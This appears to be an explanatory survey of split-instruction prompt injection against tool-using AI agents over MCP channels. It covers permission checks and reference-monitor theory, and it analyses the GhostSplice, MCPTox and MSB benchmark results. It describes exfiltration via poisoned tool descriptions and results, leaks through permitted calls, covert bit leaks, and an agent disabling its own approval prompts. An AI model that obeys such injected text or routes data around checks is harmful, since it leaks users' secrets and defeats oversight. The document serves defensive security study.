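# Split instructions, model refusals and permission checks in AI agents

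## How an AI agent receives instructions and acts on them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write code, answer support requests and do office work, usually with access to files, mailboxes and databases. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. An attacker can split a request into parts that each look harmless and place them in different texts that the agent will read. The software around the model can also prevent harm by inspecting each action the model proposes and blocking it if necessary. Both defences can fail, depending on how the agent receives text and how its actions are carried out.

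### From proposal to execution

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of text coded as numbers) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so it makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The harness, the software around the model, provides the tools and executes the tool calls. It also builds the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output.

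For example, an employee might ask an office assistant to summarise a customer's open support tickets and email the summary to the account manager. The assistant can read files, search tickets and send email. The harness puts the developer's standing instructions, a definition of each tool and the employee's message into one context and sends it to the model. The model's output names the ticket-search tool and gives the customer's name as the argument. This output is only text in an agreed format, so nothing happens outside the model until the harness reads it and passes the request to the program that runs the search. The harness then adds the call and the returned tickets to the context and queries the model again. The model can now propose an email, with recipient, subject and body as arguments, and the harness sends it. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the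 employee instead of another call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version only when it grows past a set length. Text that the agent read at an early step therefore usually remains in the context many steps later, alongside newer material.

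### The channels of an MCP server

A channel is any route by which text reaches the model, such as the employee's message. Outside tools add more channels, and many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tool servers that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard for this purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

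MCP's name for the harness is the "host". The host opens a separate connection, a "client", to each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host combines the context that comes from all the servers, while a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server. The office assistant might get its ticket search from one company's server and its email tool from another's. Each of those servers can put text before the model in several ways, most of which appear in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

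- Tool descriptions. The model has to know that a tool exists before it can call it, so the harness fetches a list of tools from the server and places it in the context. Each entry contains a description in ordinary language, written by whoever built the server.
- Argument schemas. A tool's definition also sets out the arguments that the tool takes, and each argument can carry a description of its own. A "recipient" field may come with a sentence about what belongs in it.
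- Tool results. These are whatever the server returns after a call: text, images, audio, links to files. Error messages travel by the same route, and the harness should pass them on so that the model can correct its call and try again.
- Server instructions. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) allows a server to supply general guidance, addressed to the model, on how to use it. Some harnesses put this guidance into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained in a post for server builders.
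- Sampling. Here the server asks the client's model for a completion, that is, for a piece of generated text.

Servers can also offer "resources" (documents and other data) and "prompts" (message templates for users), according to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025).

These channels reach the model at different times, which matters for security. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that descriptions and schemas enter the context before any tool runs, so a server can influence the model even if the agent never uses its tools. A server can also change its list of tools later and notify the harness to fetch it again. The NSA guide describes a demonstration that exploited both facts. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation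 and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The harmful text led the agent to expose message data from the trusted server. The two servers were not connected to each other, but the agent's context contained text from both.

Unlike the other channels, sampling uses a separate, nested model call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server writes the messages for that call and may also propose a system prompt and tools. By default, the nested call contains nothing from the main conversation, so text placed there does not appear alongside text from the other channels. It can still affect the main conversation indirectly, because the model's answer goes back to the server, which can include it in a tool result. The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026, but existing implementations will keep working for at least twelve months.

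### Why text can act as an instruction

Apart from sampling, a server's channels usually lead into the same context as the user's request. In Codex, messages in that context carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), and tool results have a separate type. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the content, and does not prevent the model from acting on a sentence in a tool result. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise centres on the point that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

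Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document, email or ticket that the model will read. Indirect injection is more serious in agents because the model can act on what it reads.

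An attacker can split a harmful instruction across several texts. For example, one text that the office assistant reads might define a label for the payroll file, while another, arriving through a different channel, contains a request to send the labelled item with a message. Definitions of abbreviations and requests for attachments are both routine, so each text is harmless when read alone. Each part of a split instruction is called a fragment. The fragments amount to a request to send out the payroll file only when the model connects them.

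It would be hard to train that ability away, because ordinary work depends on it. The employee in the earlier example asked for an email to "the account manager" without naming anyone. To do what the employee wants, the assistant has to find the manager's name in a ticket and put it in the email, which is the same operation of filling in a label in one text with information from another.

### The attacker's position

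The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, is fairly narrow. The attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads, or one server that the agent is connected to. The attacker does not control the model, the user's request or the harness. (A user who feeds a harmful task to an agent piece by piece is a different adversary, since in that case the request itself is hostile.)

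An outsider who controls only text can attack an agent through tool results. For the office assistant, this could be as easy as filing a support ticket. Willison (2025) relayed a demonstration by the security firm Cato against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes workplace software. An external user submitted a malicious ticket, an employee later had an AI assistant process it, and the assistant carried out the attacker's instructions with the employee's access rights. Someone who runs a connected server can place fragments in tool descriptions, schemas and server instructions as well as results. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) covers attackers who run a server and sorts their possible attacks into twelve categories, with a working demonstration server for each.

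Running a server gives an attacker only limited control over the agent. If the harness keeps to MCP's design, the server receives the arguments of calls to its own tools and little else of the conversation, so the attacker must write the instruction fragments without knowing what the user will ask. The agent must also have access to something worth stealing. The Hacker News (2026) noted that GhostSplice, a set of tests that split one instruction across MCP channels, starts with the attacker's server already connected by the developer and the target files already readable by the agent.

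Those conditions are fairly common in practice. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The office assistant has all three through its files, tickets and email tool, and it needs them to do its job.

### Where refusals and permission checks act

A refusal is the model's own decision not to attempt an action. Instead of making the tool call in the cycle described above, the model writes a message declining the task, or omits the harmful step and continues with the rest. Refusals come from training and depend on how the model interprets its context. If the model never treats the fragments as parts of one harmful request, it has no reason to refuse.

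A permission check happens later, after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. Code outside the model allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person, according to a set of rules called a policy. For the office assistant, a policy might allow every ticket search, deny email to addresses outside the company, and require the employee's approval before any attachment is sent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. Instructions in the prompt can change what the model tries to do, but they don't change these rules.

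When an instruction is split into fragments, the permission check has an advantage over the model. By the time the check inspects a call, the fragments have been combined, and the arguments contain an actual attachment and an actual recipient. The check can apply its rule without interpreting the texts that led to the call. However, it may have very little information beyond the call itself. An email that sends the payroll file to an outside address could be theft or the monthly delivery to the company's accountant, and the two calls can look alike. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a similar gap on both sides: traditional firewalls cannot inspect the intent behind an MCP message, and a model's safety filters cannot determine what executing a tool will lead to.

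The check also has to come before the harness sends anything. If an attacker runs the server, a call to one of its tools can leak data even if the agent never sends an email, because the harness sends the call's arguments to the server. The MCP specification therefore recommends that the harness show a tool's inputs to the user before it calls the server.

That is a recommendation, and the people who build the harness decide whether to follow it. The specification also advises that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but its 2025 overview states that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the host the final programmable control point before a tool runs, which makes gaps in its coverage important. Codex had such a gap when Bolin described it in January 2026. Its sandbox, which limits file and network access, applied only to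 Codex's own tool for running commands, and tools from MCP servers had to supply their own safeguards.

### Attempt and effect

Measuring an attack on an agent takes two rates because the defences act at different points. The attempt rate is the share of trials in which the model issues the disallowed tool call, and the execution rate is the share in which the disallowed action takes effect. Suppose that a split instruction reaches the office assistant in 100 trials, that the model tries to send the forbidden email in 80 of them, and that the permission check lets 5 of those emails through. The attempt rate is 80% and the execution rate is 5%. Reporting only the attempt rate would make the agent seem more vulnerable than it is, while reporting only the execution rate could suggest that the model was cautious when the permission check had blocked most of the emails.

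Refusals lower both rates. A permission check mainly lowers the execution rate, but it can lower the other rate too. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an entire tool also removes it from the model's context, so the model has no such tool to call. A rule that denies only certain uses leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model makes them. When a person denies a call in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working, possibly with a different approach. One trial can therefore contain several attempts, and the check has to block all of them.

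Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence switched on. It shows how much the defence interferes with those tasks, which neither rate captures. For example, a check that denied every call would bring the execution rate to zero, but it would also leave the employee without a summary or an email.

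## What theory predicts about split instructions and about checks on actions

Even without tests, theory can explain why a judge who reviews texts one at a time can approve every part of a harmful instruction. It also shows that a permission check can strictly limit an agent's actions, however an attacker words the text the agent reads. It does not predict how often a model will refuse or whether the permitted actions are safe.

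### Passing every piece

The argument about split instructions comes from work on chatbots. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied the filters that companies place on a model's inputs and outputs. They describe a filter as a function that takes one string of text and returns it unchanged if it belongs to a set of strings the company permits. Otherwise, the filter returns a permitted string, such as an apology.

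A "mosaic prompt" attack takes advantage of the fact that the filter handles one string at a time. Let w be a forbidden text, and write it as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible piece and S is the structure that fits the pieces together. The user requests each piece in a fresh conversation and assembles w afterwards. One of the paper's examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its component functions also occur in ordinary software, so a model can reasonably write any one of them. A better filter would not help, because the filter made no mistake about any piece. The company could only forbid more of the pieces, and other users need those for legitimate work.

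The argument assumes that the user already knows S and that the pieces pass through separate contexts, so the filter never has more than one of them. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the assumption about S can be a strong one. Any text can be broken down into letters, which a model will supply, but a user who knows how to arrange them already has the text. The attack is useful only when the pieces are hard to produce and easy to assemble.

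Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about capabilities, the things a system can do. Suppose that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together enable a forbidden goal f, but neither enables it alone. Two systems that each have only one of these capabilities are safe separately but can reach f when combined, so certifying components separately does not certify the combination. For the office assistant, reading the payroll file and emailing outsiders might each be acceptable alone, but an agent that can do both can leak the file.

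Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades, and the counterexample is deliberately minimal. The paper's count of real cases is more informative, with 42.6% of 900 recorded task runs from public benchmarks of multi-tool work containing a step that needed several capabilities at once. Agents routinely combine capabilities, so a general ban on combinations would be useless. Spera instead proposes starting with everything the combined system can do, adding whatever those capabilities jointly enable, and repeating until nothing new appears. If f is not in the final set, the system cannot reach it. The calculation is fast, but it covers only the dependencies that someone has written down.

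### One reader for all the pieces

In an attack on an agent, the model puts the pieces together, rather than a person as in a mosaic attack, and it usually has every fragment in the same context. This undermines the assumption of separate contexts, and therefore the conclusion that defence is futile.

It also makes the attacker's job harder in one respect, because the agent needs S, which a chatbot user can keep to themselves. Either a fragment must state how the parts connect, or the model must infer this as it routinely does, for example when it looks up the name behind "the account manager". Once the model writes the arguments of the harmful call, its own output contains the whole instruction, so it could in principle recognise the instruction and stop.

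A model may connect two texts to finish a task without checking whether the user would want the finished task. Theory therefore can't predict how often a model that reads everything will refuse, and only experiments can show that. Theory does predict that a scanner examining each tool description or tool result separately will miss well-made fragments, however accurate it is, for the same reason that the chatbot filter misses them.

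Glukhov and colleagues note that an email tool, unlike a chatbot's filter, might itself combine permitted outputs into a forbidden action. They also discuss "global" filters, which consider several inputs and outputs together. The paper's strictest impossibility result doesn't apply to these filters, but Glukhov and colleagues still expect mosaic prompts to work against them. That seems right whenever an attacker can place some pieces outside what the filter covers. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem. An appendix sketches a system that restricts what can happen without judging texts. Users, models, tools and files all have security levels, and a tool executes instructions only from a user or model at its own level or above.

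### A check that ignores the wording

A permission check does the same for single actions. It is a function of four inputs:

check(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The state is the information the check stores, such as the number of emails sent so far or the approvals a person has given. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a monitor in nearly the same way, as a function that takes a state, a tool and its arguments and returns a decision and a new state. Its decision can only be "allowed" or "denied", and a person's approval is a separate trusted input that permits a later call.

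For the office assistant, take the three rules mentioned earlier, with the check applying them in this order:

1. Deny any email to an address outside the company.
2. Ask the employee before sending any attachment.
3. Allow every ticket search.

Suppose calls that match no rule go ahead, so the assistant can read files and send plain messages to colleagues. Fragments in a ticket and a tool description then lead the model to propose emailing the payroll file to an address outside the company. Rule 1 denies the call. Because the rule checks only the address, it would deny the call whatever nickname the fragments gave the file and whatever excuse they offered for sending it.

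This holds for any policy and any attack text:

1. Fix the policy and the state. Together they determine a set of calls for which the function returns "allow". The text in the model's context is not an input to the function, so changing the text cannot change the set.
2. The text does affect which calls the model proposes and what arguments they contain. A cleverer attack may turn a refusal into a proposal, or one proposal into another.
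3. The harness runs a proposed call only if it belongs to the allowed set. Every call that runs is therefore a member of that set, whatever the model proposed.
4. A call can change the state, and so change the allowed set for the next step. But the check computes the new state from the old state and the call, again without the text. The same reasoning then applies to the next call, and so on to the end of the run.

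An attacker can thus use text to select from the permitted sequences of calls, but not to add one. Splitting the instruction makes no difference, because the argument doesn't depend on how the model came to propose a call. It holds even if the model proposes a forbidden call on purpose. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) set this standard for their own monitor in *Agenra*.

The steps leave out "ask", where a person decides. An attacker's text may persuade that person too. An approval can also cover more than the person meant. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injected call sends private data in that email and uses up the approval, so the monitor then denies the user's own reply. If the approval applies only to the exact message, the injected call fails unless it sends that same message.

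The argument also fails if the check is a language model that reads the conversation or the agent's stated reasons, because the text is then an input to the function and the first step no longer holds.

Dongol proves a stronger result for a narrower class of agents. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. Dongol's "fence theorem" applies when the monitor withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores those tools. The agent is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing. This holds for any plan and any model behaviour that the threat model covers. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL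 has checked the proof.

The fence has to be in place before the agent reads the attacker's message. If the monitor withdraws the email tool only afterwards, an injected email can go out first. But an agent that has to answer the message it has just read would then lose the tool for answering. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies everything is also secure by this definition, which does not include utility.

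The theorem applies to agents that settle on a plan before reading anything untrusted. It assumes that each injection produces a single call and that when the model obeys injections does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Dongol excludes attacks through tool descriptions and agents whose model chooses every call. Both exclusions apply to the office assistant, so only the four-step argument covers it, and that argument does not show whether the permitted calls are harmless.

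### What the guarantee requires

The third step also takes for granted that the harness really does consult the check every time. The classic statement of what this requires is Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a panel report for the US Air Force. It describes a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three conditions:

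- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed on coverage and on size. It suspended its memory checks while performing certain work for users. One could try to close that gap by counting the whole operating system as the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

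*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three conditions to a proxy between an agent and an MCP tool server. The proxy runs as a separate process so that the model cannot edit its rules. Every tool call goes through the proxy's fixed sequence of layers, any of which can deny it. Coverage is complete only if the agent has no other route to the tools, as the paper assumes. *Kairos* (2026) criticises defences of this type for relying on such an assumption. A check that covers only an agent's declared tools cannot enforce complete coverage, which depends on how the system is set up. For example, an agent with an unmonitored browser can bypass the check.

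*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode (CVE-2025-53773) in which a comment in a source file told the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Because the check was not tamper-proof, the agent could remove the approval rule, and the attacker didn't need to find wording that satisfied it. In the four-step argument, letting the agent remove the rule amounts to giving the text a way to write to the policy.

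Software builders can separate a model's proposals from the host's authorisation of them without claiming to have proved the system safe. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present a harness that does this, and they state that it provides no formal safety guarantee.

### Harm within the rules

Even a perfect reference monitor enforces only the policy it has. Suppose the attacker runs the server behind the office assistant's ticket search. The fragments lead the model to read the payroll file and then run a ticket search with a list of salaries in the search text. Rule 3 allows every ticket search, so the harness sends the salaries to the attacker's server.

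| Proposed call | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email the payroll file to an outside address | 1 | Denied |
| Email the payroll file to a colleague | 2 | The employee decides |
| Search tickets for a customer's name | 3 | Allowed |
| Search tickets for text containing salaries | 3 | Allowed, and the data leaves the company |

The company could restrict searches to names on its customer list. That would stop this leak, but it would also stop an employee from searching for an error message. Somebody also has to think of the rule in advance, because, as Shivakumar and colleagues say, a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. They describe an agent that may send the public part of a report to a designated address. Their original policy checked that the text was public, but it would have let the agent send unrelated public text. They had to add a rule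 about which tool must have produced the text.

The action that the user requested can also cause harm. Dongol considers an agent with the task of paying the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory a further £1,000, the agent makes two payments instead of one, and a policy of one payment per task would block the extra one. If the instruction is to change the payee to Mallory, the agent makes only one payment, which the policy would allow. The second case still meets Dongol's criterion for integrity, because an agent that ignored all injected instructions would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named Mallory. The instruction therefore gains the attacker nothing that a forged invoice would not. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of prompt injection, but an agent can meet the criterion and still send the user's money to an attacker.

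The payroll case is an instance of an older problem, the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

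The compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a particular file. Adding rules did not fix this, because each new permission created holes in programs that had been secure and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

An agent is in much the same position. It acts on text that other people wrote, using the employee's access rights. When a ticket leads the office assistant to open the payroll file, the check allows it because the employee may open that file, and nothing in the call shows that the ticket's author wanted it opened.

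Hardy's solution was the "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no token for it. This is hard to copy in an agent because the model mixes requests from every channel in one context. The harness would need to know the source of each argument, which provenance-tracking systems try to record.

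### What a single run cannot reveal

Checks of this kind cannot enforce some policies, however carefully the rules are written. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before a violation. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, not about the future or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

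This limits the policies it can enforce. The policy must allow each run to pass or fail on its own, without comparison to other runs. If a run has already failed at some point, nothing later can redeem it, because the monitor has to decide at that point. And every failure must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these requirements are "safety properties", which say that some specific bad thing never happens. Schneider proves that monitors can enforce only safety properties. (They cannot enforce all of them: a monitor cannot guarantee a response within ten seconds, since it has no power to stop the clock.)

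"Never email an outside address" is a safety property, but "Never reveal anything about salaries" is not, because whether an email breaks the second rule depends on what the assistant would have written if the salary had been different. Suppose the assistant tells an outsider that a meeting is on Tuesday. If it was following an injected instruction to write "Tuesday" when a salary is above some figure and "Wednesday" when it is below, the email reveals information about the salary. The same email would reveal nothing about the salary if the assistant would have written "Tuesday" in any case.

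A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading any file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". After the first file read, it halts the program at any attempt to send. This rule is a safety property, and it blocks the flow of information from files to messages. It also blocks many harmless messages, including any summary that the office assistant bases on a file. Dongol's fence involves a similar trade-off, except that untrusted text triggers the fence.

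The stricter rule works only if "send" includes every way of sending. Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system, and a policy writer could easily overlook one like the ticket search above. Even a blocked call can leak information. Dongol describes an injection that makes an agent fetch a permitted web address if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden one if it is 1. The monitor correctly blocks the forbidden request, but an attacker who notices that no request arrived learns that the bit is 1.

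### From attempts to effects

These arguments explain how the attempt rate and the execution rate fit together. Let the block rate be the share of trials with an attempt in which the check stops every disallowed call. If calls that pass the check succeed, then:

execution rate = attempt rate × (1 − block rate)

If a split instruction produces an attempt in 82% of trials and the check blocks 99% of attempts (both numbers are invented), the execution rate is 0.82 × 0.01, or 0.82%. Halving the attempt rate through better refusals would halve the execution rate, and so would raising the block rate from 99% to 99.5%.

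The 99% block rate depends on what the model attempts as well as on the check. A check based on fixed rules returns the same result whenever it receives the same call in the same state. A 99% block rate therefore means that the rules covered the attempts in 99 of every 100 trials and missed something in the other one. An attacker who discovers what the rules missed can target that gap every time.

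Suppose that a share q of the trials with an attempt now use harmful calls that the policy permits, while the check still blocks 99% of the rest. The block rate becomes 0.99 × (1 − q). With q at one half, it falls to 49.5%, and the execution rate rises to about 41%. With q at 1, the check blocks nothing and the execution rate is the full 82%. The check has not malfunctioned at any point. (The calculation counts an action as disallowed if it goes against what the user wanted. If "disallowed" meant only "against the policy", these harms would not appear in either rate.)

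However, the attacker may not find a permitted route to the same goal. If the company ran its own ticket server, the search would no longer send salaries to an outsider, and the attacker might only be able to send a colleague a misleading message. A test can't show whether the attacker has such a route if it uses only attacks designed without the policy in mind.

The two factors in the formula may also depend on each other. If a model refuses the blatant cases, its remaining attempts resemble ordinary work, and a policy written for ordinary work is most likely to allow those. Combining an attempt rate from one experiment with a block rate from another could therefore underestimate the execution rate.

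## Tests that split one instruction across tool channels

Theory does not settle how often a model will refuse a split instruction when it reads every fragment. The most direct measurements come from GhostSplice, which the ASSET Research Group, a hardware and software security team, disclosed in August 2026. The group compared how often models complied with a harmful request given in one piece and with the same kind of request divided between MCP channels. Other researchers had already tested complete instructions in a single channel, and their results help estimate how much of the GhostSplice effect comes from the splitting itself.

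### The GhostSplice tests

The group ran its tests in isolated software projects containing fake credentials, according to The Hacker News. In the two-piece version, the attacker's server offers a tool with a few blandly named fields, and the tool's definition mentions no sensitive file. A later tool result specifies which files belong in which fields, including a private login key, customer data and the project's source code. An agent that connects the two texts reads the files and fills in the fields with their contents. The data leaks as soon as the harness sends the tool call.

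These fragments look less harmless than the ones in the theoretical argument. The tool result contains the private key file's name, so a scanner that searches for such names could flag it without reading the tool's definition. But nothing in the result indicates that an attacker will receive the file's contents.

For the main comparison, the group queried eleven models through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send text to a model. They used no commercial coding client, so the compliance rates mostly reflect the models' own decisions and are close to attempt rates. Average compliance rose from 42% when the instruction came in one piece to 82% when it was split in two. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B went from 0% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 stayed at 0%.

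### Where the 40 points come from

A few models account for most of the rise. If GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B are among the eleven, they contribute 300 points to a total that the average divides by eleven, which comes to about 27 of the 40 points. Subtracting them gives the average for the other eight models (assuming that every model has equal weight):

| Models | One piece | Two pieces | Rise |
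|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 42% | 82% | 40 points |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| The other eight, by subtraction | 58% | 75% | about 17 points |

So the other eight models complied with the one-piece request more often than not. For them, splitting made a bad result somewhat worse.

The 82% average must leave out at least one of the three Claude models. If all three were among the eleven models, their 0% scores on the split version would limit the average to 8/11, or 73%, even if the other eight complied every time. With two models at 0%, the average reaches 82% only if the other nine all scored 100%. The group's broader results table has fifteen rows, and the missing models presumably appear there. Adding them would lower the split average to between 64% and 75%, depending on how many are missing.

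The average also depends on which models a researcher picks. The less often a model complies with the whole request, the more its compliance can rise after splitting. The share of non-compliance that disappears after splitting may be more informative. Over all eleven models, non-compliance fell from 58% to 18%, so roughly 70% of it disappeared. The share was about 40% for the eight models in the last row of the table and zero for the Claude models. The 40-point average is therefore of little use for predicting how splitting would affect a particular model.

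The models' ages may explain part of the difference. The three models with the largest rise date from 2024 and early 2025, and the three Claude models are newer. But being recent doesn't protect a model by itself, since GPT-5.4 scored 90% or more inside two coding clients.

### What a score of 0% covers

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the more obvious secrets but sent proprietary source code with a live access key written into it. The group's table still lists Sonnet at 0%. Source code containing a live key is as sensitive as a file of passwords. Sonnet seems to have noticed some of the secrets without concluding that it should not fill in the form at all.

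The scoring rule determines whether a partial leak counts as a successful attack. Suppose a split instruction tells the office assistant to email the payroll file and a customer list to an outsider, but the assistant attaches only the customer list. A researcher who requires both files would record a failure, while one who counts any forbidden file would record a success. The attempt rate should include this trial because the model issued a disallowed call. A fuller report would list what left the machine in each trial, since an attacker may need only one item, such as a working key.

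The Hacker News gives only percentages, but how precise they are also depends on the number of trials. If a model leaks in none of 10 trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its true leak rate is 26%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. With no leaks in 100 trials, the limit falls to 3%. The 100% scores are uncertain too, since a model that leaks in all 10 of 10 trials could have a true rate as low as 74%.

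These limits apply only to repeats of the same test. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% through the API but 100% in a three-piece test inside the coding client Cursor, which used a different number of pieces and different surrounding software. The Hacker News cautions against reading any of the scores as a general compliance rate, or a 0% score as meaning that a model is "unaffected".

### Complete instructions in tool descriptions

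The one-piece baseline of 42% is close to the result in *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which put complete harmful instructions into tool descriptions and found an average success rate of 36.5%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the models, tasks and scoring all differ. But both results show that many models follow a harmful instruction from a tool server even when the instruction isn't split.

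Wang and colleagues built the 1,312 test cases in *MCPTox* around 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, whose description tells the agent to do something harmful with a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never has to run. An attack succeeds if the model proposes the harmful call, so the success rate measures how often models attempt the call, excluding trials in which the model's output was invalid.

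Wang and colleagues report on 20 agents but tested only 16 models, because they ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 both with and without its reasoning mode. The attack's success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Reasoning made Qwen3 much more vulnerable, raising the rate from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version. They think the attack exploits a capable model's skill at following instructions. That seems plausible for these models, but the Claude results in GhostSplice show that a capable model need not score badly.

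Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the harmful instruction and carried on with the user's task. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the harm was supposed to come from a legitimate tool, but the attacker still changed what the agent did. A low success rate in *MCPTox* is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises attacks, and a model that overlooks an instruction in one place may follow it in another.

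The most successful attacks changed one argument of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed function, and in 26.7% when a different request triggered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still fits the user's intent. A changed argument would also get past a permission check that covers only the choice of tool. The office assistant's rule against outside addresses would catch a changed recipient, but only because the rule inspects the argument.

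Wang and colleagues wrote generic attacks and did not optimise them against a particular defence. An attacker who can change the attack after each failure may therefore succeed more often than these fixed attacks did.

### The same instruction in different places

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested several channels with the same ten models. They ran 2,000 attack cases on real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace, for example to find out whether a file had changed. Their success rates are thus execution rates, for agents with no added defence. The average over all models and attack types was 40.4%. (The paper's introduction mentions nine models and a peak of 75.83%, which do not match its own results table. In the table, the model with the highest average is DeepSeek-V3.1, at 60.9%.)

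The four attacks below are the most relevant to GhostSplice. The first puts a complete instruction in a tool description. The second puts it in a tool result disguised as a new message from the user. The third does both. The fourth adds a field to a tool's form for information the tool does not need, and contains no instruction.

| Model | Tool description | Tool result posing as the user | Both | Extra field |
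|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 55.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 63.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 98.8% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 45.7% | 56.1% | 76.5% |

How often a model followed an instruction depended heavily on the channel, and the effect went in opposite directions for different models. GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in the fake user message but followed about half of those in tool descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B followed none of the instructions in tool descriptions and 63.9% of those in the fake user message.

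In GhostSplice, Llama went from 0% to 100% when the request was split. In *MCP Security Bench*, the same model went from 0% to 63.9% without any splitting, when a complete instruction was moved from a tool description to a tool result and presented as coming from the user. The two-piece version of GhostSplice also uses a tool result, to deliver the fragment that names the files. If the one-piece request arrived by a different channel, the change of channel could explain some of Llama's rise in GhostSplice.

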